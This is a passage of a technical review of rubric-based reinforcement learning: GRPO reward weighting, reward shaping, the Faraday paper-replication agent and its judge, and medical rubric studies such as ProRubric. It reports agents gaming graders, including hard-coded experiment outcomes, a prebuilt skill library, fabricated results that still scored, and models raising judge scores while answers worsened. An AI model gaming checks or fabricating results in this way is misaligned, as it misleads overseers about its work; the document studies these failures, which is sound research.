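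If none of the attempts gets the result, each reward is the code score times the weight on code. Changing that weight scales the rewards and their standard deviation equally, so it cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training pushes the model toward the first attempt just as hard whether code counts for 99% of the rubric or 1%. A low weight on code therefore doesn't weaken that push on tasks where the model can't yet get results.

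If the fourth attempt gets the result, the weights determine whether training makes that attempt more or less likely. When results carry 20% of the weight, its reward of 0.36 is below the group average of 0.45, so training makes the only successful attempt less likely. When they carry 40%, it scores 0.52, the highest in the group. Results need more than 29% of the weight for the fourth attempt to beat the average and more than 37.5% for it to rank first. If it met only a tenth of the results requirements, those thresholds would rise to 80% and 86%.

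Changing how GRPO normalises rewards doesn't necessarily help. To stop GRPO from treating small and large differences in reward alike, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before weighting and adding them. In the example above, this would enlarge the differences in code scores. With weights of 0.6 for code and 0.4 for results, the fourth attempt would be slightly below average (−0.11) instead of first, and results would need 54% of the weight to rank it first.

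*CorrGRPO* (2026) changes only the divisor that GRPO applies to each attempt's distance from the average reward. This can change the size of an update, but not which attempts are above average.

Another option is to skip the division, so that a low weight on code produces small updates. This also stops GRPO from magnifying small inconsistencies in a judge's scores.

The evidence on dropping the division is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved training when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, but made little difference on maths problems with exact rewards. When Liu, Dong and colleagues dropped it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to use software tools, none of the trained model's answers had the required format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Rubric scores from a judge are probably closer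 to the noisy rewards.

### Experiments that vary the weights

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested whether lowering the weight on an easy reward reduces that reward's influence on a model's behaviour. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and a much easier one for staying under 4,000 tokens. They held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

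The first two cuts to the weight on length had very little effect. On the AIME competition problems, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under Liu, Dong and colleagues' own method. The model's control of length clearly loosened only when the weight fell to 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty. The cancellation in the GRPO example may also contribute, since the weight on length has no effect in a group whose answers are all wrong or all correct.

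Giving credit for length only when the answer was correct had a much larger effect. Under GRPO, the share of AIME answers over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the untrained model's 55.4%. With this change, lowering the weight on length steadily relaxed the limit, as intended.

Other comparisons also found small effects. *RUBAS* (2026) trained three models to act more safely, using either weights that the judge chose for each task or one fixed set. The fixed weights did as well or slightly better on safety, by 0.1 to 3.0 points, and usefulness changed by at most a point. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from exam design that estimates how hard each criterion is and how well it separates strong attempts from weak ones. The average score was 0.2 points lower than with ordinary GRPO on one model and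 0.1 higher on another. However, the answers were 11% to 48% shorter, so a change in the reward can alter behaviour while barely changing the score.

None of these experiments involved replication. In replication, the gap in difficulty between writing code and matching results is probably much larger than the gap between giving a short answer and giving a correct one, so small changes to a rubric's weights may shift an agent's effort even less.

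### Partial credit is not reward shaping

A trainer might defend code credit as a temporary hint that guides the model toward results. Reinforcement learning has a well-known way to give hints without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed potential-based reward shaping, which gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds a reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

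F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back, so going round in circles earns nothing. The behaviour that was best under the original reward is still best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any added reward of another form could make worse behaviour optimal unless the task has some special structure.

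Code credit looks like a potential, since it rises as the agent writes more of the required code. The problem comes when the attempt ends. Adding up the shaping rewards over N steps cancels all the potentials in between and leaves

total = original reward + γᴺ · Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The first state is the same for every attempt, so its potential can't affect which behaviour is best. The final state's potential can, because that state depends on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. Unless γ is very small, shaping makes the agent prefer the state worth 0. Grześ shows that the guarantee holds if the potential is zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of time.

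For a replication agent, the last step would therefore have to cancel all the credit for code. Submission A from the earlier example, which has all of the code and no results, might gain 0.60 along the way but would lose it at the end. Under a rubric score, A keeps the 0.60, so working code, or code that looks as if it works, becomes a goal in its own right.

Taking the credit back would restore the guarantee but remove the benefit for GRPO as most trainers use it, with one reward for the whole attempt, because every failed attempt would total zero, as if only results counted. Shaping can help only a method that learns from rewards as they arrive during the attempt. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several such methods, shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with the potential as its initial estimate of each state's value. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may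 be to start with one that already writes good code, rather than rewarding the code in every attempt.

### Weights for importance and weights for difficulty

Starace and colleagues weighted PaperBench's requirements by importance and deliberately ignored difficulty. Liu, Pei and colleagues added difficulty when they built their experiment from 15 of the papers. They wrote ten tasks for each paper and weighted easy, medium and hard tasks 1:2:3:

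score = Σ(points earned × difficulty weight) / Σ(points available × difficulty weight)

The original requirement weights still set the points within each task, and a partly met requirement earns half its points. Liu, Pei and colleagues said they added the extra weights because they expected the structured packages to help most on hard tasks, and because most agents complete the easy tasks, such as setting up a model, whatever material they have.

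Their results for each level of difficulty make it possible to estimate the scores under other weights:

| Material given to the agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Weighted 1:2:3 | Equal weights | Weighted 3:2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured package | 85.1% | 68.5% | 54.5% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Paper and repository | 80.2% | 62.9% | 46.0% | 57.4% | 63.0% | 68.7% |
| Difference in points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

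The package scores higher under any weights because it leads at every level. Weighting by difficulty lowers both scores by about five points and widens the lead slightly.

Weights based on difficulty could affect behaviour more, because they can offset the time that hard work takes. In the budget example, this would require a weight ratio of 2.5. But they can also make a tedious side experiment count for more than the paper's main claim. Difficulty also depends on the agent, so weights that suit one model may be wrong for its successor.

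Higher weights on hard tasks also raise the reward for faking results on them. In 3 of the 30 runs, the agent made up results. The judge noticed, but the scoring formula doesn't fail a run for fabrication, so those runs still scored 38.2%, 40.8% and 55.0%.

Some training methods adjust the weights as the model learns, to account for both importance and difficulty. *MetaRubric* (2026) sorts criteria into four classes, from "nice-to-have" to faults that a response must avoid, with a higher base weight for each successive class. It then shifts weight toward groups of criteria that the model still fails, within limits meant to preserve the rubric's priorities. *Focal Reward* (2026) also favours criteria with the most room for improvement, and those criteria improved most during training.

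On a replication rubric, either method would probably move weight from code to results as the model's coding improved. That would help only once some attempts match the paper's results. Until then, a results requirement adds zero to every reward in the group, whatever its weight.

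## Replica: training an agent on a replication rubric

In August 2026 the AI research company Inherent published *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, a study that used rubric scores to train an agent to replicate papers. It introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers, and Faraday, an agent trained on most of those tasks. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks. But the scores came from the same kind of judge used to train Faraday, and in Inherent's check, human experts agreed with that judge only slightly more often than chance.

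### One figure in one hour

In each task, the agent has to reproduce one figure from a paper. It receives the paper with that figure removed, plus the figure's caption. It then has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to write the code, run the experiments and hand in its own plot with a write-up. It can use the internet but may not look up the original paper or any code based on it. If the experiment is too big for the hour, the agent is supposed to run the most faithful smaller version it can and explain what it changed.

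The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers published between the 1990s and 2026. The 68 held-out tasks come from papers that apply AI to science, in fields such as weather forecasting and materials.

Faraday is a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model, and is instructed not to write code. It plans the experiments, hands the programming to OpenAI's Codex tool in small pieces, and decides what to do with the results. Codex ran GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training and GPT-5.5 for the last stages and the final tests. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is therefore between that model working alone and the same model taking directions from a much smaller one.

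### A rubric written without the figure

A language model writes a separate rubric for each task, without seeing the original figure. The judge scores each of five dimensions from 0 to 1, and the total is the unweighted average of those scores.

| Dimension | What earns credit |
|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | The right panels, axes and curves, whatever the colours or layout |
| Claim reproduction | The trend or difference that the figure is meant to show |
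| Implementation fidelity | The paper's actual method, at a smaller scale if necessary |
| Experimental effort | Signs that the agent investigated problems and reran experiments |
| Scientific integrity | Completing the task without cheating |

The rubrics describe the work that would earn different scores. One task comes from a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network with a memory. The paper tests whether adding "peephole" connections to that memory helps a network learn precise timing. An attempt scores 0 for implementation if it trains only one version of the network, with or without peepholes, 0.5 if it builds both versions but leaves out some of the peephole connections, and 1 if it builds both properly, even with fewer runs than the paper used.

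The rubric's writer had to guess part of what this figure contains. Another figure in the paper compares the two types of network, so the rubric asks for two curves here too. A plot with one curve scores 0.5 for visual fidelity, so a perfect copy would lose marks if the original has only one curve.

In some of the rubrics, an agent gets full marks for claim reproduction if it reproduces most of the claim and clearly flags the part that failed. RECLAIM's scale doesn't allow this.

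The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It works in the agent's container, so it can read the code, the history of changes and the write-up. Unlike PaperBench's judge, it can also rerun the code if a result looks doubtful. But GPT-5.5 is also one of the competitors, and it writes Faraday's code. If the judge prefers its own style of code, that would help both GPT-5.5 and Faraday against Claude.

### Equal weights and no alternatives

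Inherent tried only equal weights, so we can't tell from the study whether Faraday would have behaved differently if, say, the paper's claim had counted for half of the score. Reproducing the claim counts for 20% of the score, the same as drawing the right panels and axes. Submission A from the earlier example, which has all the code but no runs, could score up to 0.40 for implementation and integrity, and perhaps a little more for effort, without producing a figure. Submission B would get full marks on any figure in the half of the paper it had replicated.

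Because the weights are equal, a zero for integrity removes only 0.20 from the score, but an agent that invents its data can also lose marks under other headings. One sample rubric gives 0 for claim reproduction if the agent made up its curves, and another gives 0 for effort if it fabricated them without training a model. An invented figure with perfect axes might keep little more than the 0.20 for visual fidelity. Faraday's instructions include a stricter warning that fabricated results will score zero, but all of these penalties depend on the judge noticing the fabrication.

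If all attempts score the same on claim reproduction, its weight doesn't affect which attempts training favours, as in the worked GRPO example.

### From three judgements to a training signal

To measure how much noise the judge adds to the reward, Inherent took 16 groups of eight attempts and had two judges score every attempt eight times. One used the rubrics, and the other used the same general prompt for every task. Averaging three scores from the rubric judge reduced the noise as much as averaging eight from the simpler one. In the later stages of training, the reward was therefore the mean of three judgements:

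R = (J₁ + J₂ + J₃) / 3

Faraday made eight attempts at each task, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven.

An attempt lasts about 50 turns, and in each turn Faraday writes something or uses a tool. GRPO normally gives every turn the same advantage, so a good attempt reinforces its wasted turns as strongly as its best decisions. To avoid this, Inherent's judge also gives each turn k a weight uₖ, scaled so that

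Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of tokens in that turn. Training multiplies the advantage of every token in the turn by uₖ. Because the weights average 1 across the attempt's tokens, they shift credit between turns without changing the overall size of the update.

Suppose an attempt has turns of 1,000, 3,000 and 1,000 tokens, and the judge gives the opening turn three times the weight of each other turn. The scaled weights are about 2.14, 0.71 and 0.71. If the attempt's advantage is +0.10, tokens in the opening turn get about +0.21 and tokens in the other two get about +0.07.

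Assuming that none of these weights is negative, they can change how strongly training reinforces or discourages a turn, but not which of the two it does. If an attempt scores above average, training reinforces every turn with any weight, including one in which the agent took a shortcut. The judge can only limit this by giving that turn a weight close to zero. In a poor attempt, training discourages the turn with the highest weight most, so a good decision in such an attempt also needs a low weight. The judge therefore has to assess how far each turn was responsible for the outcome rather than how good the turn was.

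*Dr.Credit* (2026) trains agents that research a question by searching for evidence. Its judge records the support collected so far for each rubric item and credits a turn only for the support it adds. The method normalises these credits across the group's turns and adds them to the GRPO advantages instead of multiplying, so a useful search can end up with a positive advantage even if the final answer was poor.

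Over 577,585 turns of Faraday's training, the judge put most weight on the early and middle parts of an attempt, and more on turns that handed work to Codex than on other turns. This is plausible, since the agent chooses what to test in its early turns. But Inherent's human studies checked only how the judge ranks whole attempts, not how it weights turns.

### What happened without turn weights or Codex

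Inherent took a late version of Faraday and continued training it with and without the turn weights. The average reward kept rising with the weights, but without them it collapsed after 50 steps. Around the same time, the randomness of that model's output rose sharply and then collapsed too.

This result appears to come from a single run. Faraday's main training had already lasted 489 steps with one judgement per attempt and equal credit for every turn. The last 107 of those steps used one-hour tasks and GPT-5.5, so longer tasks alone probably don't explain the collapse. The turn weights may matter only late in training.

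In another experiment, Inherent trained the original Qwen model without Codex, so it had to write its own code. At the same number of steps, it scored consistently below Faraday, although it had 60 minutes per task and Faraday then had 30. Its training collapsed after about 300 steps. The run used the settings from Faraday's final stage, presumably including the turn weights, so those weights don't guarantee stable training. Neither experiment tests the effect of averaging three judgements.

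### Faraday against Claude and GPT-5.5

In the main comparison, an agent's score on each task was the average of the judge's scores for eight attempts. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks. Faraday came first on 60% of the held-out tasks, or about 41 of 68, which is well above that. This result is more informative than its 73% on the training tasks, because Faraday had trained on each of those about 27 times.

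Faraday's advantage over Claude on the training tasks came from experimental effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity. The two scored about the same on implementation fidelity and integrity.

Better instructions did not give GPT-5.5 the same advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the GPT-5.5 agent's prompt over 24 rounds, using earlier attempts and the judge's comments on them. The final prompt describes much of what the judge rewards. For example, it states that admitting to a shortcut earns no credit for fidelity, and that honestly reporting a mismatch scores far better than manufacturing a match. It also includes a complaint that agents submit their work with more than 40 of their 60 minutes unused, which is similar to the early stopping on PaperBench.

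This prompt did not meaningfully improve GPT-5.5's score. Giving an agent the prompt is fairly close to showing it the general part of a rubric, and it changed the score much less than training did.

Inherent's tests of how far Faraday's skill extends are weaker. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight larger experiments with up to eight hours and eight GPUs each, but that could easily be luck. Claude also altered 20 tasks by changing either the dataset or the claim, and the judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. The margin is big, but Inherent never checked the judge's preferences against people's on tasks of this kind.

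### Do people agree with the judge?

All these results depend on a judge that Faraday had been trained to satisfy over hundreds of steps. To check the judge, Inherent asked 19 experts to rank sets of six attempts at the same figure, without telling them which model had made each attempt. The experts produced 76 rankings across ten tasks.

Inherent measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 on average for random ones and −1 when one reverses the other. Six attempts make 15 pairs, so τ can also be expressed as the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties:

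| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate runs | 0.66 | 12.5 |
| Simpler judge, two separate runs | 0.46 | 11.0 |
| Two people | 0.30 | 9.8 |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 8.9 |
| Simpler judge and a person | 0.15 | 8.6 |
| Random order | 0 | 7.5 |

The rubric judge agrees with itself far more than it agrees with people. Experts' rankings agree more with each other than with the judge's, although agreement among experts is also low. These figures are probably lower than they would be on typical tasks, because Inherent chose the ten tasks on which its two judges disagreed most.

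*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes the rubric judge as more consistent than the simpler one and closer to human opinion. The evidence for consistency is good, but the evidence for closer agreement with people is weaker. The judges differ by only 0.04 in τ, and when they ranked a pair of attempts in opposite orders, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

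Inherent's other human study looked only at cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both Claude and GPT-5.5. Eleven people ranked one attempt from each agent, again without knowing which was which. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with about 14 expected by chance. So people usually agreed with the judge's clearest verdicts, but as Inherent acknowledges, cases chosen this way can't show whether people prefer Faraday's work on average.

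For four of the papers, the company also asked authors what they thought of Faraday's attempts. Their comments included praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and a complaint that a chosen problem was "probably too easy".

### Two baselines that hard-coded the outcome

Inherent read through the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest. In some of them, the baseline agent had supplied by hand what the experiment was supposed to produce.

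One figure comes from a paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves a coding agent by repeatedly modifying it and keeping an archive of the results. The figure shows whether the improvements still help with other models and programming languages. Faraday ran the search and transferred the best agent it found. The baseline skipped the search and instead wrote and tested an agent like one the search might have found.

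Another figure is from the paper on Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saves the skills it learns in a library. The experiment tests whether those skills help with crafting tasks that the agent hasn't seen before. Faraday had the agent learn its skills first, whereas the best Claude attempt started with a ready-made library that already included skills for solving the target tasks.

Both shortcuts could produce a believable figure, so a grader that compared only the finished plot with the original might well accept them. A judge that reads the code can see that the experiment never tested the claim.

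Faraday's own programmer, Codex, tried something similar on a figure from the LSTM paper. When the network failed to learn, Codex began to build a solution by hand instead of training one. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked.

These examples show what kind of work the judge rewards. Inherent picked them for their large score differences, so they provide very little evidence of how often any of the agents takes shortcuts.

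### Does judging in hindsight reduce reward hacking?

Inherent suggests that this kind of training may give an agent less reason to hack its reward, because a judge that looks back over the whole attempt is a moving target, unlike a check specified in advance. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* says that the company is still investigating whether its methods help.

The argument has some merit, because a judge that sees the whole attempt can penalise a trick that nobody anticipated, such as Claude's ready-made library. A fixed program could catch that trick only if its author had anticipated it.

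But the target probably changes less than Inherent implies. Each task's rubric sets the criteria in advance, the judge applies them in much the same way each time, and each task came up about 27 times in training. The judge's consistency makes it a better source of reward, but it also means any blind spot would last long enough for a model to find it.

Faraday's scores don't offer much support either. Less reward hacking should show up most clearly in the integrity score, where Faraday only matched Claude. There may have been little room to improve, since the rewritten prompt for GPT-5.5 describes integrity as "largely solved". A more basic problem is that the integrity score comes from the same kind of judge, so cheating that fooled the judge would count as honest work. Faraday's system prompt also contains a section on authenticity that the other agents didn't get, although the task rules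 forbade every agent to fabricate results.

A proper test would train two copies of a model, one on a fixed check and the other on a judge's assessment of whole attempts, and then have people look for cheating in both. An easier test is whether people also prefer attempts from later in training. Inherent's experts ranked attempts from four stages of training, so the data for a rough version of this easier test already exist.

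### Training on plans that nobody carries out

The closest evidence on this question comes from a study that judged finished research plans and never ran an experiment. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used one model to extract a research goal and a list of requirements from each of thousands of papers, and another to cut each list to ten. They then trained Qwen3-30B to write a plan for each goal without seeing the requirements. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans:

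reward = requirements met / total requirements − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or isn't marked up as instructed, and 0 otherwise, so an overlong plan can never score above zero. Goel and colleagues added the limit because early versions of the model wrote longer and longer plans, which are likely to touch on more requirements.

A plan meets a requirement only if the relevant part also follows seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding unnecessary cost. Breaking any guideline therefore loses the credit for that requirement, and the reward adds up the credit for the requirements met. When Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model without the general guidelines, it scored 19.8%, compared with 29.7% with them. This comparison favours the full method because the test also applied the guidelines.

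To find out whether the training had worked, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals:

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is a more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
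| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is better human evidence than Inherent has for Faraday, because the researchers did not pick the goals by how far ahead the trained model was. The experts also judged 84% of the requirements to be necessary for a good plan. But the trained model did worse on both questions about carrying out the plan.

The model's grades for its own plans help explain why. They rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model that Goel and colleagues used as an outside check. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. On cost and effort, the model's grades improved while Claude's got worse. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results, so the experts never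 saw plans from after the divergence.

A model can evidently learn to get higher scores from its judge without doing better work, even when the judge grades finished work against a rubric. The parallel with Faraday is loose, since the judge in this case was a fairly small model grading text from a copy of itself. Inherent's judge is much stronger and can inspect logs and code. It could still have weaknesses, and finding them would require a similar outside check during training.

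The reward for plans also can't reflect whether a plan fails when someone tries it, and even the experts' answers about outcomes are predictions. A plan with three unnecessary experiments can look more thorough than a simple one and meet more requirements, and the grader has to estimate how much time and effort the extra work would take. On Replica, an agent that attempts too much can run out of time before it has a figure, and then it loses marks for both the figure and the claim, so needless complexity can lower the score even if the judge never notices it.

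## Training experiments that change how criteria are combined

In 2026 several research groups trained models on rubric scores and varied the rule that turns marks on separate criteria into one reward. They worked with written answers, mainly in medicine, science, dialogue and writing. None trained an agent to replicate papers, as Inherent did with Faraday, so anything their results suggest about replication is an inference.

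The clearest result comes from medicine, where training on a weighted sum of criteria raised a model's rubric score, but its answers did much worse on criteria that physicians had written. Combining the same criteria in other ways reduced this decline but did not eliminate it.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A model can gain undeserved credit in two ways. The judge may pass a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the judge may be right about every criterion while the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

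They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers but had no part in the training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

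| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the panel considered most of the credit the model newly gained late in training undeserved. The most common error, about a third of 53,447 cases, was passing a criterion with several required parts when the answer had only some of them. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

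Many replication requirements also have several parts, so a judge with this tendency might pass a script that ran on only one dataset when the requirement covers several.

A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the base model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the base model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

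The content of the rubrics suggests why. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on criteria that reward being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Code leaves in replication rubrics also mostly check that something is present, and no list of required parts can cover every shortcut an agent might take.

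When the panel judged without a rubric, its instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which may have widened the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they describe the link between the rubrics' content and the decline in quality as a correlation.

### A fixed price for every criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on the weighted sum. The usual reward for an answer is

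R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if criterion i holds and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is its weight, which is negative for faults. The study limits the result to between 0 and 1. If pᵢ is the model's chance of meeting criterion i, then without this limit the derivative of the expected reward with respect to pᵢ is wᵢ divided by the sum of the positive weights.

That rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or on what else the answer gets right. With equal weights, correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care adds as much reward as reminding them to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while the reminder is easy to produce, so the reward doesn't favour learning the decision first. This argument about the reward doesn't prove that training will find the easier option.

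The study's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all of its criteria hold:

R = Σₖ Wₖ · (product of qᵢ over group k) / Σₖ Wₖ

Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, ignoring minus signs. For a desired feature, qᵢ is 1 if the answer has it. For a fault, qᵢ is 1 if the answer avoids it. If pᵢ is now the chance that qᵢ is 1, and the criteria are independent of each other, the rate becomes

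∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / ΣW) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in group k)

Suppose a group of four equally weighted criteria has 40% of the total weight, and the model independently meets each of three easy criteria 90% of the time and the important one 10% of the time. Under the sum, the expected score rises with the probability of meeting any one criterion at a rate of 0.10. If the group earns credit only when all four criteria are met, that rate is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03 for an easy criterion and 0.4 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.29 for the important one. The same small increase in probability therefore raises the expected score nine times as much for the important criterion as for an easy one.

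A replication rubric could group the code, execution and results leaves of each experiment in this way. If the agent almost never matches a result, it would earn almost no credit for its code, and many GRPO groups would contain only scores of zero.

ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. One rubric, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric sorts them into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The first group covers recognising an emergency, and it earns no credit if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

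In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict on the whole paragraph, so the training reward only approximates the formula. Credit still adds up across groups, so an answer can make up for failing one group by passing another.

### Higher scores and worse answers

The study trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps under each rule, with three runs per rule, and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which is the kind of score the training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria from physicians that were not used in training, such as whether an answer makes an urgent referral clear or buries it in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

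| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, important criteria count more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
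| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |

The model trained on the weighted sum gained 5.5 points in coverage, but its appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric model met both in 5,277 characters.

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost by training on the sum, and grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9. Both resulting models still scored far below the untrained one. ProRubric seems only to slow the decline. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness under ProRubric fell from 50.3 after 50 steps to 35.3 after 300, while under the sum it fell from 35.9 to 23.8.

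Two judge models that compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model's medical answers in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

All-or-nothing credit doesn't appear to be essential. ProRubric did about as well when each group of criteria could earn partial credit, and so did a single score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist. The better rules all avoid marking each criterion alone and adding up the marks. The partial-credit result matters for replication, where strict rules produce so many zeros. When the study put all the criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

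### Measuring the incentive before training

The study also tested the rewards without training anything. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
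| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points. Dropping the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, which is less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. If the two effects add up, an answer that drops the advice and names one more item gains over six points.

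Grouping removed the reward for naming an item but did not increase the penalty for omitting the key advice. Even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points for that omission. ProRubric's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from giving less credit for easy additions, and less from penalizing the omission of key advice.

### Length, judge and weights

Longer answers seem to explain little of the fall in appropriateness. The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, but a limit that made its answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness by only about a point. The choice of judge affects the size of the measured change more than its direction. GPT-5.6-luna, from another company, ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness also fell, but by 8 points instead of 28.

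Under the weighted sum, a penalty for moving too far from the original model restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. A milder penalty worked better with ProRubric, which then scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. That may be the study's best compromise between the two measures.

Changing the weights didn't help. The study tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, and subtracted points for needless tests, but appropriateness was still 25.3. Giving results more weight in a replication rubric might also have little effect.

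The study added a criterion to every rubric requiring answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the criteria did. The new criterion covers nearly the same things the physicians' criteria measure, so the improvement isn't surprising. But it supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that gaps in the rubric matter, and it weakens the claim that the sum is the main cause.

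The weights in a rubric may also differ from the influence that each criterion really has. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that this influence is

influence = weight × (average score when met − average score when not met)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of working code and 50% of broken code, but 95% of matching results and 5% of wrong ones. Working code then raises the expected code score by 0.4, while matching results raise the expected results score by 0.9. If code has three times the weight of results, it has only about 1.3 times the effect on the expected reward. The judge's errors would already have weakened the incentive to write correct code, and they would also add noise to the reward.

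Correcting for this can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues used the true answers to give every criterion equal influence, the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction magnifies the noise in the criteria that the judge marks least clearly. On PaperBench, those would probably be the code leaves.

### Where the effect was weaker

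To compare fields, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 200 prompts in each and four general criteria for appropriateness, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. The table shows the change in appropriateness after training, and how much the weighted sum rewards two cheap edits:

| Field | Change under weighted sum | Change under ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
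|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
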